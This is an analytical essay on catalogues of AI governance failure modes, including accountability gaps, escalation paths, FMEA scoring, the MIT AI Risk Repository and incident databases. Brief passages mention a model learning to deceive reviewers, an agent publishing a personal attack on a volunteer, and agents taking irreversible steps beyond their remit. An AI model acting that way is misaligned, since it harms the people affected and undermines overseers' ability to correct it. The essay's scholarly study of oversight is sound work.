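# Catalogues of AI governance failure modes: how oversight breaks down and whether the categories hold up

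## What it means for AI governance to fail

AI governance is how people and institutions make decisions about AI systems, oversee them and answer for the results. It includes laws and regulators, contracts between the firms that build a system and the organisations that use it, and the committees, sign-offs and complaint procedures inside each organisation. Technical controls within a model, such as a filter that blocks certain outputs, are a separate subject. Governance failures can hurt people even when the software works as its makers intended.

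Many authors have tried to list the ways such breakdowns happen. For example, nobody had the authority to stop the system, the warnings never reached anyone who could act, or nobody answered for the outcome. Each item on such a list is a *failure mode*, meaning a recurring, nameable way in which an arrangement stops doing what it is meant to do. An organised list of failure modes is a *catalogue*, though authors often call theirs a taxonomy or a typology. Judging a catalogue requires some idea of what the arrangement was meant to do.

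### An office in working order

A *governance arrangement* consists of the roles, rules, procedures and reviews people use to make decisions about, oversee and answer for an AI system. Most of this exists on paper, and *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) describes governance and oversight in terms of formal structures, policy frameworks and decision protocols. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026) sets a harder test, under which an organisation can govern a system only if it can identify, among other things, who has authority over it and how correction occurs. The test applies to the system as people use it, because different workplaces can use the same software differently.

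In a hypothetical case, a city benefits office buys a model that gives every claim a fraud score from 0 to 100. If the score is above 80, the office holds the payment and a caseworker investigates. The head of benefits may suspend the model at any time, and must do so if a monthly sample shows that most of the held claims were honest. A caseworker who doubts a score sends a form to a review officer, who has five working days to reply and reports any pattern to the head of benefits. A claimant can appeal to a tribunal. The office must then explain its decision, and the tribunal can order it to pay.

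The head of benefits has *decision authority*, the recognised power of a named person or body to approve, change or stop an AI system. A job title alone is not enough. Poudyal (2026), in *Stress-testing university AI governance*, checked the public documents of five Western Australian universities against 15 scenarios, ranging from AI-assisted drafting to an agent that acts across several university systems. A university got full marks for authority only if its documents named a decision-maker, criteria, a process and a route for review. Universities fell short in 50 of the 75 pairings of university and scenario. In all 50, the documents mentioned a responsible role, but too generically to establish who could decide. One researcher did all the coding, and public documents reveal little about how a university handles a live case, but the result does show that documents can easily appear to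 assign authority without doing so.

The form, the review officer and the report to the head of benefits make up the *escalation path*, the route by which a warning travels from whoever notices a problem to someone with the authority to decide what to do. Even good monitoring software may not replace this route. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Cloud services differ greatly from welfare claims, but a caseworker who has met the claimant is, if anything, better placed than a cloud engineer to notice what the monitoring misses.

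*Accountability* has the least settled meaning of the terms. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complained that it had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the example, the office is the actor and the tribunal is the forum.

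Courts, auditors and even journalists can serve as the forum, which need not be the actor's superior. Bovens insists that some consequence must be possible, since otherwise the actor is merely passing on information, but it need not be a formal punishment such as a fine. He avoids the word "sanction" because it would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still secure redress.

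This rules out two things that people often call accountability. If the office publishes its error rates, that is transparency, which may help a forum but does not create one. If the city council orders the office to raise the threshold from 80 to 90, that is control, which can be exercised entirely before the office acts, without anyone having to justify anything. Accountability concerns past conduct, although an office that expects hard questions will often behave better beforehand.

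Whether accountability has failed depends partly on what it was meant to achieve. Bovens points out that people want accountability for different reasons: to give voters control, to prevent abuse of power, and to help agencies learn. The same arrangement can serve one of these purposes well and another badly, and adding more and more forums can itself become dysfunctional.

### Breaking one link at a time

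Now suppose the model wrongly treats the irregular pay of shift workers as a sign of hidden income. A night nurse gets a score of 91, the office holds her payment, and she misses her rent.

Oversight can fail when a warning arrives but nobody who receives it can act on it. Suppose the caseworkers spot the pattern and send up the forms, and the head of benefits reads them. But the city moved the model to its IT department during a reorganisation. The head of benefits now believes that IT must decide, IT considers suspension a question of benefits policy, and the vendor will act only on a written instruction from "the client". In a subtler version, the head of benefits is still the model's official owner, but the payment software cannot process a claim without a score and only the IT director can change that. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) calls this "nominal responsibility",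 meaning that someone is responsible on paper but lacks the authority to intervene.

In a second version of the case, the head of benefits has the authority to switch the model off and would gladly do so, but the escalation path is broken. The caseworkers correct each bad score by hand, and their team leader closes the forms as one-off errors because her targets count open forms. The monthly report to management gives the number of held claims and the money saved but doesn't mention shift workers. From outside, this office looks the same as one whose head knew and did nothing. Investigators need a record of who passed what to whom to tell the two apart, which is why Sidhu and colleagues include approval and escalation pathways among the things an organisation should preserve for them.

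In the last variation, both of those links hold. The forms arrive and the head of benefits suspends the model in the third week, but by then the nurse has lost her flat. When she asks for an explanation, she gets a letter about an irregularity in an automated check. She can't appeal to the tribunal, because it hears appeals only against final decisions and a held payment is not one. No other body can make the office explain itself, so nobody holds it to account for what happened to her, even though it stopped the model. Conversely, a tribunal may condemn an office in which no one had the power to stop anything.

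### Cause, failure mode, fault and harm

The technical fault and the basic harm were the same in all three cases: the model misread irregular pay, and a nurse was left without money for rent. Only the *failure mode* and its *cause* differed. The causes were a careless reorganisation, a target that rewarded closing forms, and a gap in the tribunal's jurisdiction. Retraining the model would remove the fault, but the team leader would still close forms, so the next fault could also go uncorrected. Telling her to stop might work for a month, but she would still be rewarded for closing forms if the target stayed.

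Harm, technical failure and governance failure can also occur separately. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) notes that the database, a public collection of reports, includes cases in which AI led to harm without any technical failure, such as deepfakes, where the software does what its user wants. An escalation path can also stay broken for years while the model happens to score everyone correctly. Such a failure leaves little trace in collections of incidents. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the AI Incident Database accepts near harm as well as harm, while the EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by harm that has occurred. A broken escalation path that nobody has yet needed meets neither definition.

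Catalogues often put all of this in one list. The framework of Nguyen and colleagues, drawn from 15 papers and 27 expert interviews, has 20 themes. Nominal responsibility is one of them, and it is a failure mode in the sense used here. Profit prioritisation is another, and it is a cause. Systemic opacity is a property of the technology. In fairness, Nguyen and colleagues were after something else, namely the conditions under which accountability becomes impossible, and they do trace which conditions feed which. But anyone who used the list to count failures would soon have trouble. When they applied it to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, a single episode matched conditions in several categories at once. (The agent had published a personal attack on a volunteer who rejected its code.)

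Lists of risks have a similar difficulty. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks taken from the MIT AI Risk Repository, including both "governance failure" and environmental harm. Among the experts who objected, one called governance failure a direct cause of other harms, and another said that a failure to govern is not a harm to those who govern. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) says more generally that some categories in the repository's list of risk domains could equally count as causes.

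Causes are harder to separate from failure modes than faults are from harms. According to *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), which comes out of auditing practice, systems discriminate because no process required a fairness check before deployment, not because bias is unsolvable. The missing check is a cause of the discrimination. It is also a failure mode, because it is the point where governance broke down, and its own cause is someone's earlier decision that checks were too slow or too expensive. Catalogues of governance failure modes cover these points of breakdown rather than the causes of a system's behaviour.

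### Inside organisations, between them, and in public regulation

Nearly all the problems described so far occurred inside the benefits office. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) uses "governance failure" for such internal problems, where an organisation has ethics committees, audits and reporting procedures but has lost practical control of its AI systems.

Failure can also occur between organisations. Suppose the vendor learned last year, from another city, that its model misreads shift pay, but a confidentiality clause kept it from telling anyone else. The office's authority, forms and appeals could all work properly and the nurse would still lose her payment, at least until the caseworkers found the flaw themselves. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes this situation, in which one member of the supply chain knows of a risk but does not share it, most likely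 for commercial reasons, and the user never learns of it. It also describes a harder case, in which the risk arises only from the combination of several suppliers' technologies, so nobody had the knowledge to pass on. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit on how far along such a chain any one participant can see.

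Finally, public regulation can fail. There may be no law requiring the office to have someone who can suspend the model, or there may be a law but no inspections. The AI Act has such a rule for high-risk systems. Organisations that use these systems must give oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" (European Commission, *Article 26*). The European Parliament backed changes to the Act in June 2026 (*AI Act*, 2026), and the duties for most high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). The postponement is not in itself a failure of regulation, but it means an office could leave its model without an overseer who has the necessary authority for another year and not breach Article 26.

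Authors use "governance failure" for all three levels, often without saying which they mean. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, the phrase refers to regulation and oversight that do not keep pace with AI, a far broader problem than a lost form in a benefits office. The ambiguity arises partly because definitions of "governance" differ. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) quotes a handbook definition that covers any process by which "societal activity is organised, coordinated, steered, and managed", which excludes very little. *A Framework for Responsible AI Systems* (2025) reserves "governance" for an organisation's own practices and calls the public rules "regulation", so a defective statute would not be a governance failure.

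Short lists for general readers tend to mix the levels. Monash Lens' *Responsible AI is now a governance risk, not an ethics debate* lists four common gaps: no clear owner, limited oversight before deployment, weak escalation, and responsibility split between builders, users and regulators. An office could repair the first three largely by itself, but it would need the vendor and the legislature to repair the last. Nguyen and colleagues are more careful and treat diffusion of responsibility within an organisation, diffusion between organisations, and unclear regulation as separate themes.

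### Where the disagreement lies

Writers on AI governance hold four main views about the value of catalogues of failure modes. Some think people can list the failure modes before anything has gone wrong, while others think sound categories can come only from recorded incidents. A third group thinks breakdowns arise from the way controls interact, which a list of separate items may miss. A fourth thinks incentives and power matter more than the categories do. These groups disagree about four questions of fact: whether the categories fit documented failures in public agencies, whether they fit those in companies, whether independent coders put the same case in the same category, and whether using a catalogue helps anyone foresee or prevent harm.

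## The case for listing failure modes in advance

Anyone who read the benefits office's rules closely could have found the gap in the tribunal's jurisdiction before the nurse lost her flat. People who favour listing failure modes in advance think many weak points are like this, because an arrangement has a limited number of jobs and each can go wrong in a limited number of ways. Someone who works through them patiently will find many of the gaps on paper, without waiting until somebody gets hurt.

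A list helps partly because people forget things. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 74 documents that classify AI risks and sorts their contents into 24 subdomains. The average framework covered 8 of the 24, and the fullest covered 20. Some omissions were surely deliberate, since the frameworks had different subjects. Still, an official who drafts rules from memory, or from any one of these lists, will probably overlook something others have already thought of.

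A shared vocabulary also helps. Slattery and colleagues borrow a term from psychology, "jingle jangle fallacies", for giving different things the same name or the same thing different names. "Privacy", for instance, can mean that a model does not leak its training data or that citizens are free from government surveillance. In the benefits office, "ownership" could cause the same confusion. The IT director may think of the code, the finance team of the budget, and the head of benefits of the power to suspend the model. If a list has separate entries for "nobody maintains the system" and "nobody can stop the system", they will find out sooner that they disagree about what "ownership" means.

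A list of failure modes can also show what existing standards leave out. Standards mostly set out what an organisation should do, and gaps are hard to notice from the standard alone. A reviewer with a separate list of failures can check whether the standard addresses each one.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Listing failure modes in advance is modelled on an engineering method called *failure mode and effects analysis*, or FMEA. A team lists the functions of a system or the steps of a process, works out how each could go wrong, and identifies the cause and impact of each failure. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li et al., 2025) describes these steps and contrasts them with its own study of incident reports, which starts after the failure has happened.

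The team then rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs and for how hard it is to detect. Multiplying the three ratings gives the *risk priority number*, which runs from 1 to 1,000. A worksheet can have hundreds of lines, so teams start with the highest numbers and carry on until time or money runs out. Two lines for the benefits office might look like this, with invented ratings:

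| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings about the model never reach the head of benefits | The team leader's targets count open forms | Honest claimants go without money for months | 9 | 4 | 7 | 252 |
| The review officer answers forms with a stock phrase | One officer has too many forms | Caseworkers have to ask again and lose a few days | 4 | 9 | 7 | 252 |

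Both failures get a 7 for detection because neither would show up in the monthly report. Multiplying the scores gives 252 for both (9 × 4 × 7 and 4 × 9 × 7). Yet few people would give a frequent nuisance the same priority as a rarer failure that leaves families without money.

The trade magazine Quality Digest gives a more extreme pair, 10 × 1 × 9 and 1 × 10 × 9, both of which multiply to 90. The ratings are only ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, and multiplying the ratings makes sense only if it is. Small differences of opinion also change the product a lot. A slightly more optimistic team that rated the first line 8, 3 and 6 would get 144.

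The car industry's handbook no longer multiplies the ratings together. In 2019 American and German industry bodies replaced the product with a table of "action priorities", according to Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number (RPN)*, and the engineering body SAE International added the method to its own standard in 2021. The table gives each combination of ratings one of three priorities, so a team can put a severity of 9 ahead of a severity of 4 even when the products match. The useful part of FMEA is going through the functions one by one. Scoring is the weakest part, and the argument for catalogues of governance failures hardly depends on it.

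The 2019 handbook also offers a way to separate causes from failure modes. Its "failure chain", as Quality Digest describes it, puts the failure mode at whatever level the team has chosen to study, the effect one level up and the cause one level down. The missing fairness check, which looked like both a cause and a failure mode, is a failure mode for someone studying how an agency approves its systems and a cause for someone studying the decisions those systems produce. Both classifications are correct, so a catalogue has to keep to one chosen level, which few governance catalogues do.

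*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that FMEA is one of the techniques in IEC 31010, the international standard on risk assessment. Researchers have started to apply it to AI. In an example from *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), the component is the training meant to make a model follow human wishes. The failure mode is that the model learns to deceive, and the cause is that training rewards answers that trick human reviewers. The example lists severity as catastrophic, occurrence as low but not zero, and the chance of detection as extremely low. Much of the method's appeal is that a team can fill in such a line without any incident reports.

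FMEA is harder to apply to governance. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, adapt it to AI and distinguish four levels of failure: technical components, the loop in which a system acts and checks its actions, the conduct of AI agents, and "network and governance". That last level mostly covers groups of AI agents that pass work to one another. The paper puts unclear escalation paths elsewhere, among the human and organisational conditions that influence technical failures. It also notes that people who record AI failures rarely record how much the system was used, so nobody can turn the counts into rates. A brake manufacturer can base its occurrence rating on the number of brakes returned, but the benefits office would be guessing when it rated lost warnings a 4.

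### A catalogue for public agencies

In 2023 the UK Cabinet Office warned civil servants not to put sensitive official data into generative AI tools, which many of them were already using for drafting and correspondence. In *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations*, Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026) start from this episode and try to list the ways AI undermines cybersecurity governance in government. They searched four academic databases, added documents from standards bodies and security agencies, and looked for recurring mechanisms of failure, without interviewing anyone or coding cases. They kept a mechanism only if it was specific to AI, relevant to the public sector, attributable to an institution and distinct from the others.

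The result has ten causes in seven domains, ranging from procurement to staff behaviour. One cause is the "governance vacuum", in which IT, cybersecurity, legal and procurement units each have a formal mandate, but no mandate covers frontline staff who use AI tools, so no unit is accountable for an incident. Another is "shadow AI", meaning tools that employees use without the organisation's knowledge. The other eight are missing rules for buying AI, exposure through suppliers, overloaded security teams, alert fatigue, data that ends up in foreign jurisdictions, opaque decisions, poor AI literacy among staff, and "speed asymmetry", which means that an employee can adopt a tool in minutes while a new rule takes months or years.

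The count of ten causes is questionable because the list was supposed to contain only distinct mechanisms, and two of the ten are described as amplifying other problems. All ten are in the tables, but the text has headings for only nine. The one without a heading is staff literacy, which the text says amplifies three problems grouped under technical opacity: outputs nobody can interpret, officials who accept them uncritically, and citizens who cannot contest them. Speed asymmetry has a heading, but Salahuddin and colleagues write that it "does not produce a specific failure type" and that it amplifies all the other causes. A reader who removed these two amplifiers and counted the three opacity problems separately would still have ten causes, but the list would be different.

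Three pathways lead from the causes to what Salahuddin and colleagues call failure modes. In accountability failure, nobody can trace an incident to a responsible unit, a contract owner or an audit trail. Operational resilience fails when overloaded teams find and repair breaches too slowly, and compliance fails when staff break data rules without anyone noticing. Each failure makes the others worse. For example, an agency that does not know who is responsible for a breach will also struggle to start the right response. The paper separates causes from failure modes more cleanly than most catalogues do, although a governance vacuum, which it counts as a cause, is surely itself a breakdown of governance.

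The most useful part of the paper is probably its coverage matrix, which shows how well five well-known frameworks address the ten causes. NIST, the US standards institute, publishes two of them, the Cybersecurity Framework and the AI Risk Management Framework. The others are ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management, and COBIT on IT governance. Salahuddin and colleagues rated coverage as full if a framework had explicit controls or accountability structures for the cause, partial if it had general guidance that an organisation would need to adapt, and none if they found nothing relevant. Of the 50 pairings, 6 are full, 23 partial and 21 none. They found nothing on shadow AI or alert fatigue in any of the five frameworks.

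Anyone can check a finding like this, which is a real advantage of the approach. A single clause on unapproved AI tools in ISO/IEC 27001 would refute part of the finding. Some of the details are wrong, however. Salahuddin and colleagues give the NIST AI framework full marks on opaque decisions because of its "Explain" function, but it has no such function. Its four functions are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, as they note a few lines earlier. Other passages in the framework may still justify the rating. Salahuddin and colleagues also conclude that the governance vacuum is "unaddressed" in all five frameworks, although their own table shows partial coverage in every one.

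Some of the gaps are due to scope. ISO/IEC 42001 is meant for organisations that provide or operate AI systems, so it understandably has nothing on civil servants who paste documents into a chatbot. But a ministry that relied on it would still have the gap, and Salahuddin and colleagues propose measures the ministry could take against each cause. For the governance vacuum, they propose an explicit role with responsibility for employees' use of AI. For shadow AI, they propose a way to detect it, a policy on approved uses and a channel for staff to report it.

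### Managers and engineering teams

In a governance vacuum, nobody ever had the authority. Officials can also lose authority they once had. Osadchyi, Shantyr and colleagues (2026) call this "authority drift" in *Educating Managers to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, published in the journal *Sustainability*. They argue that it happens because people who disagree with an AI system have to explain themselves and take a risk, while people who agree need no justification.

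Suppose a model gives a benefits claimant a fraud score of 91. A caseworker can keep holding the payment without writing anything. If she releases it, she has to give reasons, and she will look careless if the claimant turns out to be a fraud. After a year of this, caseworkers rarely release payments, and the score in effect decides, although the rules still describe it as advice and nobody chose to delegate the decision. This can happen with a very accurate model too, perhaps more easily.

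Osadchyi and colleagues describe several other failure modes. Accountability is unclear when a project spans IT, legal, compliance and operations but no executive owns the outcome, so after a failure people can blame the software, the data, the developers or the users. (Scholars of public administration call this the problem of *many hands*, because so many people contributed to the outcome that nobody can hold any one of them responsible.) "Governance debt" builds up as teams put off such questions. Quick fixes become permanent, pilots slip into full use, and nobody updates the risk assessment. Managers also rely too much on average performance. A model that is right in 95% of cases looks ready for wider use, even if the other 5% contains the unlawful and dangerous errors. The benefits office could have high average accuracy even if nearly all its mistakes affected shift workers.

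Osadchyi and colleagues built this list by collecting recurring patterns from academic, policy and regulatory writing. They sorted the patterns by who has authority, who is accountable, who can intervene and how the organisation measures risk, then merged them into broader failure modes. They name no databases, search terms or number of sources, so another team could hardly repeat the procedure, although they describe it as replicable. They also surveyed 100 students at two Ukrainian universities about their readiness to govern AI, but present the survey only as an illustration. Answers to questions meant to measure the same thing were barely consistent (Cronbach's alpha ranged from −0.24 to 0.43, where values near 1 indicate consistency). The case for authority drift therefore rests on its mechanism, which is quite plausible, but the article doesn't indicate how common the drift is.

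*Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (Iyer, 2026) is much more concrete. It is written for engineering managers whose teams build AI agents, meaning systems that plan and carry out several steps with little human approval. It gives 20 scenarios in six clusters: security, privacy, autonomy, change, ownership, and the boundary between teams. Each scenario has a trigger, a resulting action or exposure, and a point at which somebody in the organisation has to detect, contain or escalate the problem. A manager can ask the team whose job it would be to handle a given scenario, which is difficult to do with a category like "diffusion of accountability".

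Many of the scenarios begin with a system's behaviour, such as an agent taking an irreversible step outside its remit. Governance failures in the narrower sense are mainly in the ownership cluster. An incident may have no accountable owner, or several teams may be unable to work out where a fault lies. In an "authority gap", an alarm goes off but nobody has the power to roll the system back. The benefits office had an authority gap after the city moved its model to the IT department.

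Iyer adapted the first five clusters from existing technical and governance catalogues. The boundary cluster is new, and covers cases where one team's software treats estimates from another team's model as certain. This could happen at the benefits office, where the payment software holds a claimant's payment at a score of 81 but releases it at 79. Suppose the vendor updates the model and the scores spread out more widely around the same average of 40, so that more honest claimants score above 80. The vendor sees scores within its normal limits and the office sees numbers in the usual format, so neither has any reason to report a problem. If the vendor later restores the old version, the payments already on hold stay on hold, and nobody is responsible for finding them.

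Iyer also scored how well different kinds of team would cope with the scenarios, but based the scores on assumptions about the teams rather than on observing any.

### Sorting failures by what would repair them

The catalogues so far sort failures mainly by where or how they arise. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, sorts them by what it would take to fix them. "Contingent" failures depend on current technical limits and could disappear as tools improve. "Design-tractable" failures need better institutions of a kind people already know how to think about. "Theory-requiring" failures need new ideas about what would count as legitimate authority. The distinction is useful well beyond Rost's subject. For example, a legislature could close the gap in the tribunal's jurisdiction with a short amendment, but no improvement to the fraud model would close it.

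Rost considers a hypothetical AI system that is far more capable than any human institution and that people have given a limited constitutional role, such as checking compliance with treaties. Rost takes six conditions from political theory and AI safety research and applies them to any such authority. It must be legitimate and accountable. People must be able to correct it or shut it down (corrigibility) and to contest its power over them (non-domination). It should act only where lower levels of government cannot (subsidiarity), and the wider system of government must survive if it fails (resilience).

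On this analysis, problems with accountability and corrigibility are contingent, problems with subsidiarity and resilience are design-tractable, and problems with legitimacy and non-domination require new theory. The classification of legitimacy depends on the premise that an AI system's reasoning could be beyond human understanding. Courts in the United States have used COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Its workings are opaque because the developer treats them as a trade secret, so disclosure would largely fix the problem. But if a system's reasoning were beyond human understanding, disclosure would not help, and citizens could not judge whether its reasons were acceptable. Rost concedes that if this incomprehensibility turned out to be ordinary opacity, the legitimacy problem would be contingent instead.

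No such authority exists, so nobody could build this catalogue from incidents, and waiting for some would be reckless. The obvious objection is that Rost's choice of conditions settles the result in advance. The conditions come largely from democratic theory, which assumes that citizens can follow the reasons their rulers give, so a ruler defined as beyond their understanding is bound to fail. Rost replies that the same conditions give mixed results for existing institutions. For instance, central banks largely meet the accountability condition, while sentencing algorithms partly fail the legitimacy condition. This shows that the conditions don't rule out every institution, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, which is about a ruler whose failure almost follows from its definition.

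A companion paper, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), applies the six conditions to six present-day cases, including US sentencing algorithms, the regulation of AI medical devices and the EU's AI Act. Legitimacy and non-domination came under strain more consistently than corrigibility and resilience. One person made all 36 ratings, and one of the six cases, international nuclear inspection, is only an analogy for AI governance. Rost offers the patterns as hypotheses for other raters to test.

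### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The MIT AI Risk Repository is by far the largest of these catalogues, with 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Slattery and colleagues searched the literature in April 2024 and also drew on reference lists and experts' suggestions, which gave them 17,288 records in total. They screened 7,945 of these, using software that learned from their choices which records to show next. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43, then added another 31 from later recommendations. The collection has grown from about 770 risks to more than 1,700 over four versions, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025).

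They copied out each risk in words as close as possible to the original. To sort the risks, they started with an existing classification, changed its categories wherever risks did not fit, and repeated the process until the categories settled. They ended up with two classifications. The first sorts risks by cause, according to whether a human or an AI system brought the risk about, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. The second sorts them by type of hazard or harm, and has seven domains and 24 subdomains.

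The second classification began as a 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models. That taxonomy had no suitable place for competition between AI developers or for failures of governance, so Slattery and colleagues added both. They put "governance failure" (subdomain 6.5) in the domain of socioeconomic and environmental harm. They use the term broadly, for regulation and oversight that lag behind AI, and Saeri and colleagues adopted that sense for their survey. The subdomain has no obvious place for a team leader who closes forms to meet her targets, or for a head of benefits who doesn't know that he can still suspend the model.

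The search rules largely explain this. Slattery and colleagues excluded documents about sources of risk in general, such as "sociotechnical" sources, and documents about how organisations assess risk. They added this rule after registering their protocol, to keep only the most relevant documents. They also excluded catalogues that cover a single sector, which would rule out the list that Salahuddin and colleagues made for public agencies. Finally, they discarded 87 of the risks they had extracted because these did not fit their definition of a risk. One was an item labelled "Governance - Regulation" that did not explain how regulation was itself a risk.

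The repository leaves out most organisational failure modes by design. That was reasonable for classifying risks, but it limits how others can use the repository. Slattery and colleagues suggest that organisations use the 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews. A company could go through all 24 without asking who has the power to switch the system off. The omission also doesn't show that organisational failures are rare.

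The case for the MIT AI Risk Repository as a common vocabulary is much stronger. Governments, companies and auditors use it as a shared reference, according to its own account. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* describes a newer tool that shows risks, incidents and governance documents side by side under the same categories. How useful these shared categories are will depend on whether different people put the same case in the same category. Slattery and colleagues have not formally tested this with outsiders.

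### Lists made from other lists

Most of these catalogues are built on earlier work. Salahuddin and colleagues worked from the literature, as did Osadchyi and colleagues, Iyer adapted existing catalogues, and the MIT repository consists of other people's classifications. If an early author overlooked a common failure or imagined one that never happens, later authors can copy the mistake, and the repetition will look like agreement.

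Salahuddin and colleagues reply that a typology drawn from the literature is an accepted first step that gives later researchers something to test. They plan to follow it with interviews, case studies and several rounds of structured questions to experts. Their reply is reasonable, since an investigator who has never heard of a governance vacuum may miss one in a case file. But the typology is worth much less if nobody does the follow-up work, which so far is only planned.

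Proponents can also point out that some of the lists are based on real incidents, including at least two of the nine frameworks added to the MIT repository in December 2025. Li and colleagues worked from 499 public reports on generative AI, and a report from MITRE, a US research organisation, drew on 135 incidents with chatbots.

Iyer answers most directly, with a table matching each of the six clusters to a documented incident. Iyer matches the ownership cluster to a Canadian case where Air Canada tried to avoid liability for its chatbot's advice by calling the bot "a separate legal entity". The boundary cluster is matched to Robodebt, an Australian scheme that raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients because it treated averaged income as actual income. Iyer also showed the framework to three senior engineering managers, who recognised its contents in 90 of 94 ratings.

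Matching each cluster to a real incident shows that the clusters aren't imaginary, but it is a weak test of anything more. Iyer started with the clusters and looked for an incident to fit each one, and almost any sensible category will have at least one example in the public record. Some of the matches are also loose. Robodebt relied on simple arithmetic rather than a model that had learned from data, and the Air Canada case belongs under autonomy as well as ownership. Iyer acknowledges both points. A harder test would start with a large set of incidents that someone else had collected and count how many fit none of the clusters.

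## The case for building categories from recorded incidents

Some researchers would first collect a large number of incidents and then draw the categories from them, so that each category is justified by the incidents it sorts. They could drop a category if no incident ever fell into it, and would need to add one if many incidents fit nowhere, even if no expert had thought of it.

The AI Incident Database grew out of this idea. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, argued that even well-meaning developers fail to imagine what can go wrong once people use their systems, and that companies therefore keep making the same mistakes. The database was modeled on aviation, where investigators add their findings to a shared database that covers both crashes and lesser events, such as a cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out. Deaths per passenger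 mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, which McGregor attributes partly to this practice of investigating and recording incidents.

McGregor imagines a risk officer at a social network that is about to launch automatic translation. The officer searches the database for "translate" and finds a case in which a user's "good morning" was mistranslated as "attack them" and led to the user's arrest. No technical fix could rule out such mistakes, but the network could at least tell readers that a machine had translated the text. An officer working from a general list of risks might have found "translation errors" and assumed they were trivial.

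Incident records can't cover developments that haven't happened yet, such as the superhuman constitutional authority that Rost considers. Categories built from records can also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a classification of technical methods made before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Governance categories may go out of date more slowly, because failures such as lost complaints existed long before offices had computers.

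### What the databases collect

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide whether to accept it. Most reports are press articles. By March 2026 the database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The database defines an incident as any event in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. Neither "AI" nor "harm" has a sharp boundary, so the editors rely on what the database calls a "growing rule set".

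The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, relies on software instead of volunteers. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a daily process in which a news service first groups articles about the same event. One language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and the event takes their most common label. Of about 1,000 AI-related events a day, 10 to 30 enter the monitor. If an article appears more than four days after the event, the software will probably treat it as a new event, so the monitor may count a slowly emerging scandal several times.

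AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is a public repository that accepts submissions. It covers simple automated systems as well as AI.

The three collections treat near misses differently. The AI Incident Database includes them, such as self-driving cars that ran red lights, and has a separate class of "issues" for harm that an AI system might cause but hasn't yet. Under the OECD's definitions, an incident requires actual harm, and an event that could plausibly have led to harm is a "hazard". The OECD's *Name it to tame it* says the definitions took more than 18 months of deliberation and still leave each country free to decide which incidents and hazards to address. AIAAIC puts actual and potential harm in a single class, but according to Sidhu and colleagues, its definition requires a "sudden" event that "becomes public", which again rules out a long-broken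 escalation path.

Suppose a caseworker at the benefits office had released the nurse's payment an hour before her rent was due. The AI Incident Database could list this as an incident, the OECD could list it as a hazard, and AIAAIC could list it if it became public. In practice, none of them would record it, because journalists would not report a rent payment made on time. Aviation avoids this problem by collecting reports of near misses systematically. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system of that kind for AI.

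### Labels for causes and harms

The AI Incident Database has no official set of categories. McGregor designed it to let different groups attach their own taxonomies to the same incidents, so that technology companies and civil society groups would not have to agree on one.

One of the two most prominent taxonomies is Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF). *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) describes GMF, which is designed to capture technical causes. Annotators record what the system was for (such as translation), how it worked (such as a transformer network) and what technical fault led to the harm (such as "concept drift", where the world has changed since the system was trained). Press reports nearly always include the goal, less often the method and seldom the fault. Annotators therefore look up earlier incidents with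 the same goal, check which methods and faults were involved, and apply expert judgement.

Every GMF label is either "known", which means nearly certain, or "potential", which means a reasonable inference. In the first 41 incidents, 51% of the labels were potential. Marking this difference is an honest way to deal with thin evidence, and catalogues of governance failures would benefit from something like it. However, earlier labels guide later ones, so a wrong guess about one translation system can be repeated for the next.

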